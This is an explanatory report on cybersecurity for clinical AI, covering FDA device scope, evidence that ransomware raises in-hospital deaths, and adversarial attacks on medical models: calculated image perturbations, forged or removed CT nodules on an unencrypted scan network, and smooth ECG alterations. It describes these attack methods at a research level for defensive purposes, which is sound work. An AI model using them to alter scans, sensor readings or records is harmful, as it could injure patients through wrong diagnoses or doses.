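# Cybersecurity requirements for AI in critical health care: resilience to attack as part of safety

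## Clinical AI and the meaning of safety, security and resilience

Clinical AI is software that helps to diagnose, monitor or treat patients using a trained model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data instead of hand-written rules. Hospitals use it to read scans and flag dangerous heart rhythms, and patients use it at home to calculate insulin doses. Most of this software is connected to a network. An attacker who alters its data or model, or disrupts its availability, can injure the person who depends on it. Regulators in the United States and Europe now ask manufacturers to show that their products can withstand such attacks.

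Glucose management is a use of clinical AI in which errors can be fatal. People who take insulin must match each dose to the glucose in their blood. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little lets glucose rise, which can also kill if nobody corrects it. In a glucose management system, a small sensor on the skin sends readings to a phone, a model predicts how much insulin the patient needs, and the system recommends a dose or tells a pump to deliver one.

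One product on the US market, d-Nav, recommends doses in this way. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a phone app with separate interfaces for the patient and the physician. The patient types in readings, or a linked meter or continuous monitor supplies them through a cloud service, and parts of the calculation may run on the phone or in the cloud. The paper notes that pumps on sale at the time that adjusted insulin automatically did not use machine learning, though developers expected learned models to follow. Some used model-predictive control, which simulates the patient's future glucose levels with equations and picks the dose with the best simulated result. An attacker faces much the same chain of parts whether or not the system uses machine learning.

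| Part | Its job in the glucose system | What interference can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures glucose | Feeds the model false readings, or none |
| Network | Carries readings and commands | Alters, delays or blocks messages |
| Phone | Runs the app and often part of the calculation | Changes what goes into the app or comes out of it |
| Cloud service | Stores histories and may run part of the model | Stops the service, or exposes many patients' records at once |
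| Model file | Holds the numbers (parameters) that determine each prediction | Skews every later dose |
| Training data | Past records from which the manufacturer builds the model | Teaches the model a wrong pattern, an attack known as data poisoning |
| Display | Shows readings, doses and alarms | Misleads the patient even when the model is right |

Most of these parts come from companies other than the one that built the model. Mitra and colleagues looked for possible ways into five glucose products and listed the phone's operating system for two of them, and a cloud interface, a glucose meter and a Bluetooth link for the other three. Across 15 devices from several specialties, they judged 11 susceptible to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds the model fabricated readings while it is in use. They reached that figure by matching models against known weaknesses and possible routes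 in, so it measures exposure, not how often these products have been attacked.

### Which clinical AI is a medical device

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical device in which a trained model performs part of the medical function. Much hospital AI falls outside this definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only a subset of health care AI as devices.

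In US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists the five kinds of software that Congress excluded: administrative support, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage or display of data, and some decision support for clinicians. The statutory text in *Step 2*, a page of the FDA's online guide for software makers, explicitly includes appointment scheduling and billing in administrative support. Note writing is less clear-cut. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a tool that only transcribes clinical notes is most likely outside FDA oversight, but it could become subject to oversight if it also suggests diagnoses or treatments.

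Decision support software is the most disputed category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that such software is exempt from regulation only if it meets all four of the following conditions. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a series of repeated measurements. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. It must also let that professional check the basis for the recommendations well enough not to rely primarily on the software.

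Glucose software can qualify as a medical device for several reasons. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but the output of a continuous monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern remains a device. One of its examples is a program that checks a monitor's output every 30 minutes for signs of low glucose and alerts the patient's clinician. Another is an app that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for the patient, which is a device because its user is not a health professional and the decision cannot wait.

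Two products that look alike to a clinician can be regulated differently. The FDA may not enforce device rules for software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's own findings, but it intends to oversee software that drafts the same summary by analysing the image itself. Device rules cover only part of the danger a hospital faces, because attackers can also target software that doesn't go through device review. For example, a scheduling system that goes down can delay an operation, and a note-writing tool that omits an allergy can mislead the next doctor who prescribes.

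That part is growing. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list in September 2026, up from 1,451 in the previous year's count. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine for 154. According to the company IntuitionLabs, the total comes from the FDA's 4 September update, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive because it depends on AI-related wording in public summaries. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate such products.

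The number of authorised devices is a poor guide to danger. Radiology dominates the list, but Mitra and colleagues found relatively more reports of adverse events for devices in clinical chemistry (which includes glucose systems), cardiology and neurology. Authorisation also does not mean that anyone has measured a device's effect on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every device cleared up to December 2025 and found studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital for only three.

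### Safety terms and security terms

Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to patients and others, whatever the cause. Harm means injury, and the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) also counts care that a patient receives late, or never, because a device was unavailable. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong dose recommendation or a silent alarm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, as in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A wrong insulin dose on the screen leads to harm only if the patient takes it and nobody notices the falling glucose in time, so a designer can still reduce the risk at several points after the model makes an error.

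Cybersecurity is the protection of a system's data, functions and availability against unauthorised access or interference. Specialists usually divide it into three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or software without permission, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. In a glucose system, the physical danger comes mainly from failures of integrity and availability. An altered reading can put the patient in hospital, whereas a leaked glucose history violates their privacy. Protecting integrity can also reduce availability. For example, an app that stops calculating doses whenever a reading looks suspicious protects the patient from a false dose but leaves them without any dose.

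A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of more than 966 medical devices that found 993 vulnerabilities, only 160 of which had publicly available exploits. Exploitability is how easily an attacker could use a vulnerability. It is judged by the access, skill and effort required, not by how often attackers have used the vulnerability before, so one that nobody has yet used may still be highly exploitable.

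These judgements mean little without a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and alter, and what they want. For the glucose system, one threat model might describe a stranger within Bluetooth range who can change readings but cannot alter the model, and another might describe an employee of the manufacturer with access to the training data. Encrypting the link between sensor and phone gives strong protection against the stranger but none against the employee. Mitra and colleagues assume an attacker who gets in through another device on the same network and feeds false data to an intact model. They conclude that securing the AI-enabled device alone is not enough.

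### Robustness, cybersecurity and resilience

Engineers and regulators often run these words together, although a system can have one of the qualities and lack the others.

Robustness is the degree to which a model maintains its performance when its inputs or conditions change, whether accidentally or deliberately. If a patient sleeps on their glucose sensor and the pressure lowers its readings for half an hour, a robust model still predicts roughly the right insulin need. Cybersecurity measures instead keep fabricated readings from reaching the model, for example by having the app accept only readings that carry a cryptographic signature from the patient's own sensor.

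Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions safe during an attack, limit the damage and recover. If an attack takes the cloud service down, a resilient system warns the patient, falls back on a cautious dosing rule stored on the phone, prompts for a finger-prick test, and returns to normal only after someone has checked that the service is sound.

None of these qualities is enough on its own. Even a highly robust model is useless while its server is down. A signature proves where a reading came from, but a faulty sensor's wrong readings also carry valid signatures. A fallback helps only if the system detects a problem, which a careful attacker will try to prevent.

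### Chance faults and deliberate search

Safety engineering developed to deal with faults that occur by chance, such as worn parts, dead batteries and typing errors. Engineers estimate how often each fault happens and add safeguards until dangerous combinations of faults are rare enough to accept.

Suppose that a serious overdose requires a falsely high reading, a failed plausibility check and a silent low-glucose alarm, all on the same day. If, to use invented numbers, each occurs on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, all three coincide on one patient-day in a billion, or roughly once every three years among a million users. But an attacker who controls the phone can cause all three on the same night. The failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the risk of an overdose.

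The same contrast can be expressed mathematically. Let x be the patient's true readings, δ the error in what the model receives, and H(x + δ) the harm that follows from the resulting dose. For chance faults, the relevant measure is the average harm, E[H(x + δ)], with errors weighted by how often they naturally occur. For an attack, it is the maximum harm, max H(x + δ), over every error that the threat model allows the attacker to introduce. A model can have low average harm but very high maximum harm, because the worst error may almost never occur by chance. Testing on thousands of ordinary patients estimates the average but may never include an error that causes harm near the maximum.

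Attacks differ from random faults in two other ways. Random sensor faults affect patients one at a time, but an attacker can exploit a weakness shared by thousands of phones running the same version of an app and make them fail together. An attacker who finds one route closed may well try another, whereas wear on a part does not adapt to repairs.

Still, the problems caused by malfunctions and attacks overlap. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse event reports for devices with machine learning in which over 80% of the events involved missing or wrong data at the point of capture. Those reports mostly describe malfunctions, and they show that bad input already causes problems without an attacker. A check that catches an impossible jump in glucose is useful whether a loose sensor or an intruder caused it. The check is much weaker against an intruder who knows its limits and keeps each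 false reading just inside them.

If safety includes resistance to attackers who deliberately search for weaknesses, what a manufacturer has to show changes. The FDA regards cybersecurity as part of device safety and advises manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure mode, just as they would a battery running flat. A record free of security incidents is then weak evidence, since it may only mean that nobody has tried to attack the device. The manufacturer has to look for the worst that an attacker within the threat model could do, and then show that the remaining risk to patients is acceptable. The amount of work should grow with the danger. The FDA's guidance contrasts a simple unconnected thermometer, which needs few security controls, with one that feeds a safety-critical control loop and needs many more.

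There are good reasons for safety and security to keep separate methods and specialists. The FDA keeps security risk management distinct from the safety process in ISO 14971 because the possible harms and the factors assessed may differ. Some security failures, such as damage to a company's reputation, fall outside its assessment of safety. Engineers can measure how often a sensor drifts, but nobody has a comparable rate for attacks by a determined intruder, so assessors judge exploitability instead. Security measures can also create hazards, as when a login screen locks a nurse out of a pump during an emergency. None of this justifies leaving attacks out of the safety claim, because an overdose injures the patient in the same way whatever caused it.

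The central question is therefore how much resistance to attack a claim of safety requires, and what evidence can establish it. Perfect security cannot be the standard because, in the FDA's words, "no device is, or can be, completely secure". A safety claim therefore has to include the conditions under which it holds. For example, the maker of a glucose system might be able to show that no false sensor reading, even one chosen by a skilled attacker, can push a single recommended dose above a fixed limit. That guarantee would be useful, but it would hold only while the attacker cannot access the software that enforces the limit.

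## How cyberattacks on health care harm patients

Cyberattacks can harm patients in three ways. They can delay or prevent care by taking systems down. They can cause wrong care by altering data or commands. They can also violate patients' privacy, and some patients then avoid care because they no longer trust the people who hold their records. Researchers have measured deaths during outages and documented serious harm from leaked records, but most of what is known about altered data comes from weaknesses that companies and researchers reported, not from cases of injured patients.

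### Care delayed by outages

Most of the measured harm comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays the attacker. A hospital can lose access to its patient records, scans and drug-infusion systems at once. Staff then switch to paper, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, tested whether ransomware attacks on hospitals cause patient deaths by linking a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes the main results in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital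 rose by 34–38%.

It was not obvious in advance that cyberattacks would harm hospital patients. In an earlier manuscript of their study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay cite research showing that American hospitals often overtreat people, so a week of less treatment might have caused little damage. Their database contains 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. They focused on patients admitted before anyone discovered the attack, since the attack could not have influenced who those patients were.

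Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, with or without an attack. To remove that difference, the economists made the same comparison at other hospitals and subtracted it:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A is the percentage of patients at the attacked hospitals who died there, and C is the same percentage for the comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients in hospital on the day of the attack, and 0 marks patients discharged in the five weeks before it. In an invented example, the percentage rises from 4 to 7 at the attacked hospitals and from 4 to 6 at the others, so the attack accounts for one percentage point. The full calculation also adjusts for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients.

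The estimated increase in mortality depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. In the manuscript, the increase is 0.77 percentage points (a 20.7% rise) relative to hospitals elsewhere in the same state, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). It is 1.2 points (36%) relative to hospitals that were attacked later. These estimates amount to about 8 and 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began. The appendix to the published version also uses hospitals attacked later as its comparison group, at least for volume and revenue.

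Deaths rose more in attacks that caused worse disruption. In the 31 attacks for which news coverage documented diverted ambulances or delayed care, the increase was between 1.28 and 1.87 percentage points. But McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. One possible reason is that the attacks hastened some deaths that would have occurred within weeks anyway, which would make the loss of life smaller than the headline percentage suggests.

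The total number of deaths is modest because few hospitals are under attack at any one time. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the economists' estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance or none.

Short attacks may do much less damage. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), but a later analysis found no difference in mortality during the week of the attack. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) note in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* that WannaCry lasted less than 24 hours and that systems recovered fairly quickly.

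### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

Dameff and colleagues studied a much longer attack. On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a health system with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds in San Diego County, and the disruption lasted four weeks. The researchers examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments in a nearby, uninfected health system, comparing the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it and the four weeks after.

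| Measure at the two nearby departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median total stay for patients admitted to hospital (minutes) | 614 | 822 | 680 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
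| Median time from arrival to brain scan for suspected stroke (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 20 |

The departments received over a third more ambulances, and the number of people who gave up waiting more than doubled. Suspected stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan, which suggests that staff prioritized the most urgent cases. The study has no comparison region, so it cannot separate the effects of the attack from those of other changes that spring. Daily visits stayed well above the earlier level after the infected hospitals had recovered, so some of the increase may have had another cause.

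A later study by Pham and colleagues, which Straw and colleagues summarise, found that among people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and went to hospitals near an attacked one, survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. McGlave and colleagues, by contrast, found no increase in deaths among Medicare patients at neighbouring hospitals across the country. Both findings could be right. A few minutes can determine whether someone survives a cardiac arrest, but these patients make up a small share of admissions, so even a large change in their survival may not show up in a hospital's overall death rate.

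Straw and colleagues also looked for harms that death rates miss. They reviewed 59 published studies from 13 countries and searched health forums on Reddit, and listed 316 harms, 132 from the studies and 184 from the posts. Not all of these are proven injuries, because the list includes disruptions that clinicians on the team judged to be a safety risk. Anonymous posts are also hard to verify, so the review is better evidence of who is vulnerable than of how often harm occurs.

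One vulnerable group is people who depend on digital systems every day and can deteriorate quickly without them. Some outpatients with diabetes described losing access to their glucose sensors during an attack. Hospital staff elsewhere described having to transfer patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of too little insulin. A single attack could therefore make a patient ill at home and then slow their treatment in hospital.

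It is much harder to show that an attack killed a particular person. In 2020, news outlets reported that a woman in Germany had died after a cyberattack delayed her emergency care, but prosecutors concluded they could not show that the delay had caused her death. In the United States, a lawsuit that blamed ransomware for an infant's death ended in a settlement, which does not establish the cause either. The evidence is stronger for the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of one confirmed death and 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations. Statistical studies avoid this difficulty because they can detect extra deaths without identifying which patients would otherwise have lived.

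### Outages at suppliers

An attacker can stop treatment without entering the hospital's network or compromising the treatment machine. In 2021 an incident at the cloud service of Elekta, a radiotherapy company, took down software that cancer clinics use to manage treatment. Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* that the incident interrupted radiation treatment at several health care organisations, although nobody had directly compromised the treatment equipment. Straw and colleagues describe five patients in Ireland whose radiotherapy stopped partway through during a separate attack in 2021, which gave their tumours a chance to regrow.

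The attack on Boston Scientific, a maker of heart implants and other devices, had a narrower clinical effect. The company discovered the intrusion on 25 August 2026 and could no longer make products or ship orders. A spokesperson declined to tell The Record, a cybersecurity news site, whether ransomware was involved. According to Boston Scientific's *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026), the company knew of no effect on how implants worked or on patients who already had remote monitoring.

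Patients who had just received an implant did lose a safeguard, because clinics could not activate remote monitoring for them. A newly implanted heart monitor still recorded abnormal rhythms, but clinicians could read the recordings only when the patient came in. Boston Scientific's *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026) is dated 8 September, so the gap lasted two weeks. The company's notices do not report any injuries, but software that screens remote recordings for dangerous rhythms would have had none to analyse for these patients.

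### Altered records, images and commands

Clinicians can tell when a system goes down, but if an attacker changes what a working system displays or does, they may act on false information with no reason to doubt it.

Several recent FDA actions concern weaknesses that might allow this. In January 2026 GE HealthCare began correcting 40 units of software that displays medical images, including mammograms. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) explains that the software could expose login details on a workstation, which an intruder might use to manipulate data or disrupt the system. In March the company began correcting an image-processing server that works with some of its CT scanners. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Revolution Ascend* (2026), which covers 25 units of one scanner model, cites only "a potential security vulnerability". GE HealthCare told users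 to check any measurement on a 3D view against the original 2D images until the server was corrected. This check would also help to catch an altered reconstruction.

A July recall shows how easily such reports can be exaggerated when repeated. Patel and colleagues write that a flaw in GE HealthCare's patient-monitoring software, Portrait Core, could give an intruder privileged access and disrupt monitoring or alarms. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait Core* (2026) lists 11 units and a "Security Vulnerability" but does not describe either effect. Ten days after that recall began, the company started another for a different version of the software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait* (2026) describes an ordinary software fault that could stop monitoring and reset alarms to factory settings without an attack.

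In all three security recalls, hospitals could keep using the products while they waited for a fix, and the FDA records list no injuries. Flaws in the controller of the Impella, a pump that supports a failing heart, posed a more direct danger. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 FDA alert warning that someone with network or physical access might be able to use the flaws to take control of the device or stop the pump.

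The records that clinicians use to make decisions are also exposed. In September 2026 the chief executive of Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, disclosed that the company had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to search for security flaws. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) reports that the flaws Epic found could have let intruders reach patient data undetected. Epic paused some product development to fix them. The search did not establish whether an intruder could also have changed the records.

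Christopher Rowland, the New York Times reporter who covered the disclosure, gave a hypothetical example of why that question matters. An intruder could delete penicillin allergies from thousands of records without leaving a trace, and nobody would know which patients were in danger. Software that checks prescriptions against those records would then approve penicillin for an allergic patient, even while working correctly.

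The security company AISLE used AI to examine OpenEMR, a free medical record system that more than 100,000 health care providers use, and found security flaws. According to HIPAA Journal, a publication on health care privacy, attackers might have been able to use the two most serious flaws to read and rewrite patient data, and at least one of the most severe flaws required no login. These findings don't show that anyone altered a record.

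### Lost privacy and trust

Stolen data has already harmed patients. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that ransomware attacks exposed the health information of 42 million people in the United States between 2016 and 2021. The consequences for most of them are unknown, but a few cases are severe.

In Finland, an attacker stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients. Straw and colleagues report that this contributed to one patient's suicide. In the United States, attackers broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network and published photographs of breast cancer patients naked from the waist up. Straw and colleagues also found people who decided against therapy because they feared a leak. They may become more ill, but no hospital would record this as the result of a cyberattack.

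Patients often have no say over where their data goes. Tri-City Medical Center told patients in its *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner security incident* that an intruder had entered its records supplier's systems as early as January 2025 and taken data. Many other providers were also affected. Law enforcement asked the providers to delay telling patients during the investigation, so patients could not take precautions until later.

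### How AI has changed the attacker's work

Criminals did not need AI to attack hospitals. McGlave and colleagues describe an established market in which some groups write ransomware and others pay to use it. Intruders typically get in through deceptive emails or known flaws in software that the hospital has not updated.

By late 2026, AI had made finding new software flaws much faster. The computer scientist Rahul Gomes told Hook that finding one used to take an experienced researcher days or weeks of reading code and testing configurations. Rowland said that AI also lets attackers operate with less expertise. AISLE reports finding 38 flaws in OpenEMR in one quarter of 2026, whereas a well-known human audit in 2018 disclosed 23 after extended work. The comparison is rough because it comes from the company that sells the tool, and the two teams examined the software eight years apart. In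 October, Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*).

These discoveries came from defenders, who can repair what they find. Attackers with similar tools can look for the same flaws, and hospitals are slow to fix them. Gomes pointed out that a hospital, unlike a bank, cannot shut a system down for an hour to update it. The US market for acute care records is also concentrated, with Epic holding nearly 44% of it in 2025. Epic can therefore afford the best tools, but one flaw in its platform could expose a large share of the country's hospitals.

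It is less clear how much AI has reduced the cost of attacking a hospital. Attacks that take less time and expertise should cost less, but neither Gomes nor Rowland gave a figure. Patel and colleagues simulated a network of 100 connected medical technologies. Raising the attacker's AI capability from its lowest to its highest setting increased the average number compromised from 32 to 73. However, their equations assume that greater capability makes both the first intrusion and its spread more likely, so the simulation does not measure what attackers have gained from AI, though it can be used to compare network designs.

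### The search for injuries from manipulated models

None of the incidents above includes a confirmed injury caused by someone manipulating a clinical model. Straw and colleagues do not describe one either, although they searched for patient harm in general, not this kind specifically. Researchers have made clinical models fail in laboratory attacks, which shows that such an injury is possible.

Current reporting would probably miss an attack that harmed a patient by altering the data an AI system receives. Suppose an attacker slightly raises the readings that reach an insulin-dosing app, and the patient gets too much insulin and collapses from low glucose. This is a familiar complication, so the emergency doctor treats it and may assume that the patient misjudged a meal. If the patient complains, the manufacturer may suspect a faulty sensor. To discover the attack, someone would need a reason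 to compare the sensor's readings with those the app received.

Even obvious attacks are poorly recorded. Hospitals usually log adverse events on the same computers that ransomware disables, and some staff told Straw and colleagues that they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared losing their jobs. A hidden attack leaves the reporting system running, but nobody knows there is an attack to report. Reviews of published cases would also miss it, because they can include only recognised attacks.

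Still, such injuries have probably been rare so far, because most attackers want money. A ransom demand works only if the victim knows about the damage, so secretly changing a model's output would not help them. Attackers who want to injure people or weaken a country's health service, however, could do more damage the longer the manipulation stayed hidden. Straw and colleagues note that attacks on health care have become part of geopolitical conflicts, including the war in Ukraine.

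## Attacks on the data a model reads

An attacker can change a clinical model's output by altering the scan or sensor reading it receives, without modifying the model. Mitra and colleagues consider this easier to carry out and harder to detect than corrupting the training data or the model's parameters. The attacker may change a digital image too slightly for a clinician to notice, forge a realistic finding such as a tumour, or supply a false reading from a sensor or another connected device.

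### How a slight change misleads a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Let x be the original input, such as a chest X-ray, f(x) the model's answer and y the correct answer. Adding a change δ to x produces an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any one pixel. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains that the limit is meant to keep the change invisible or nearly invisible to people.

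Tiny changes can have a large effect because a model combines so many inputs. A simplified model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If every weight has the same size, w, and an attacker shifts each value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × εw. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 388 × εw, where 388 is the square root of the number of values. The deliberate change moves the score nearly 400 times as far, although the two look equally faint. Real models are more complicated, but researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to parts of them that behave roughly this way.

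Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, found the same contrast between random and calculated changes in practice. They tested seven foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) that analyse images of tissue. They changed each colour value by at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Random noise within that limit barely affected accuracy, but a single calculated pattern, added to every image, cut one model's accuracy at identifying nine kinds of tissue from 97.37% to 12.27%, which is close to guessing.

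A model that copes well with poor image quality may still fail under attack. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five models that answer questions about medical images, using 40 kinds of disturbance that were not aimed at any particular model. The medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54%. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) instead calculated image changes to mislead medical models of this type. Their accuracy fell to about 25%, despite strong results on unaltered images.

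### What the attacker knows and can reach

In the most damaging attacks, the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. Security researchers call these white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model's parameters and must work from its answers or from a substitute model.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) compared the two in an early medical study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The table shows how often each one was right.

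| Images given to the classifier | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible calculated patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Visible patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The attacker who did not have the target model still did great damage, but the substitute model had the same architecture as the target, which made the attack easier. Finlayson and colleagues considered a shared architecture realistic for medicine, where developers tend to adapt the same few standard networks.

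In a harder test, Wang and colleagues calculated their pattern using one foundation model and then tried it on six others that they treated as inaccessible. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% on one of these and from 96.42% to 48.69% on another. Computing the pattern took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer. The pattern was less effective on tissue images from a different collection, where accuracy dropped by about 20%. The models were classifying small tiles of tissue rather than diagnosing patients from whole slides, so the result does not show how badly a commercial product would fail.

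Knowing the patient's image also helps an attacker. When Wang and colleagues tailored a separate change to each image, the model got every one wrong, but its accuracy was 95% when they applied those changes to other images. An attacker needs a patient's image in advance to harm that particular patient, but can disrupt a whole laboratory without it.

To carry out these attacks, an attacker must get the altered data to the model. Hospitals store and share scans through a network called a picture archiving and communication system. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, secretly connected a device to its network and intercepted and altered CT scans on their way from the scanner. The scans were unencrypted, and the archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not use encryption because "it is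 not common practice".

Some attacks need no network access. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a dishonest eye doctor could stick a calculated patch on the camera lens, so that every photograph is altered as the camera takes it.

### Forged findings in scans

Limiting how much an attack changes an image's pixels does not reliably limit what a clinician would notice. Faint speckling across an X-ray can look odd, while a larger change in lung texture may look natural. So Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to redraw real X-rays with realistic differences that misled a classifier.

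The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. On images of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.79 before the attack and 0.39 to 0.56 after it. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, but in a second test with many diseases it changed for about a quarter of the images. In those cases the attack had probably altered the visible signs of disease, so a change in the classifier's output was not necessarily an error. The study used only one clinician, and the attack required full access to the classifier.

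Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator to add lung nodules to CT scans and another to remove them. Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 30 contained added nodules and 30 had real ones removed. They were fooled by 99.2% of the additions and 95.8% of the removals. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added nodules called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. An AI screening model that had won a major competition classified all 30 scans with added nodules as showing cancer.

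The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Additions still succeeded 70% of the time and removals 90%. These rates come from the paper's results section, but its introduction gives 60% and 87%. The second trial was too small for either set of figures to be precise. The deception depended on realism. When the researchers simply pasted nodules from other patients into ten scans, a radiologist who knew to look for forgeries caught all ten.

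The US health department published a briefing on this work, *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019). Making convincing fakes has since become much easier. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them entirely AI-generated. One set of fakes came from ChatGPT, which anyone can use. Hall's *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (2026) reports that after rating the quality of those images, only seven of the 17 radiologists said they had noticed anything artificial. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real from fake 75% of the time on average, and years of experience made no difference. The fakes were also medically convincing. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists identified the findings in real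 and fake images about equally well, with 92% accuracy.

An entirely generated X-ray does not show a real person's anatomy, so comparing it with the patient's earlier scans could reveal the switch. The forged CT scans would be more likely to pass that check, because most of each scan came from the patient.

### False readings from sensors

An attacker who alters the readings that a heart monitor or glucose sensor produces over time has to keep them consistent with how the body behaves. The usual methods for altering images, when applied to a heart tracing, leave square-edged jumps that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, developed a way to make smooth changes instead. Expert clinicians could not tell the altered recordings from real ones, but in the paper's examples, a neural network mistook a normal rhythm for atrial fibrillation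 (a common irregular rhythm), and atrial fibrillation for a normal rhythm, with 100% confidence.

Researchers have more recently looked for a single pattern that an attacker could add to anyone's recording. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, found a smooth pattern, at most 0.2 millivolts high, that misled its target model 82% of the time. It misled models with two other architectures 58% and 31% of the time, and it succeeded 29% and 35% of the time on recordings from two other datasets. A heart monitor's maker could not rely on these lower rates for protection, but they show that results from one model and one dataset exaggerate how general an attack is.

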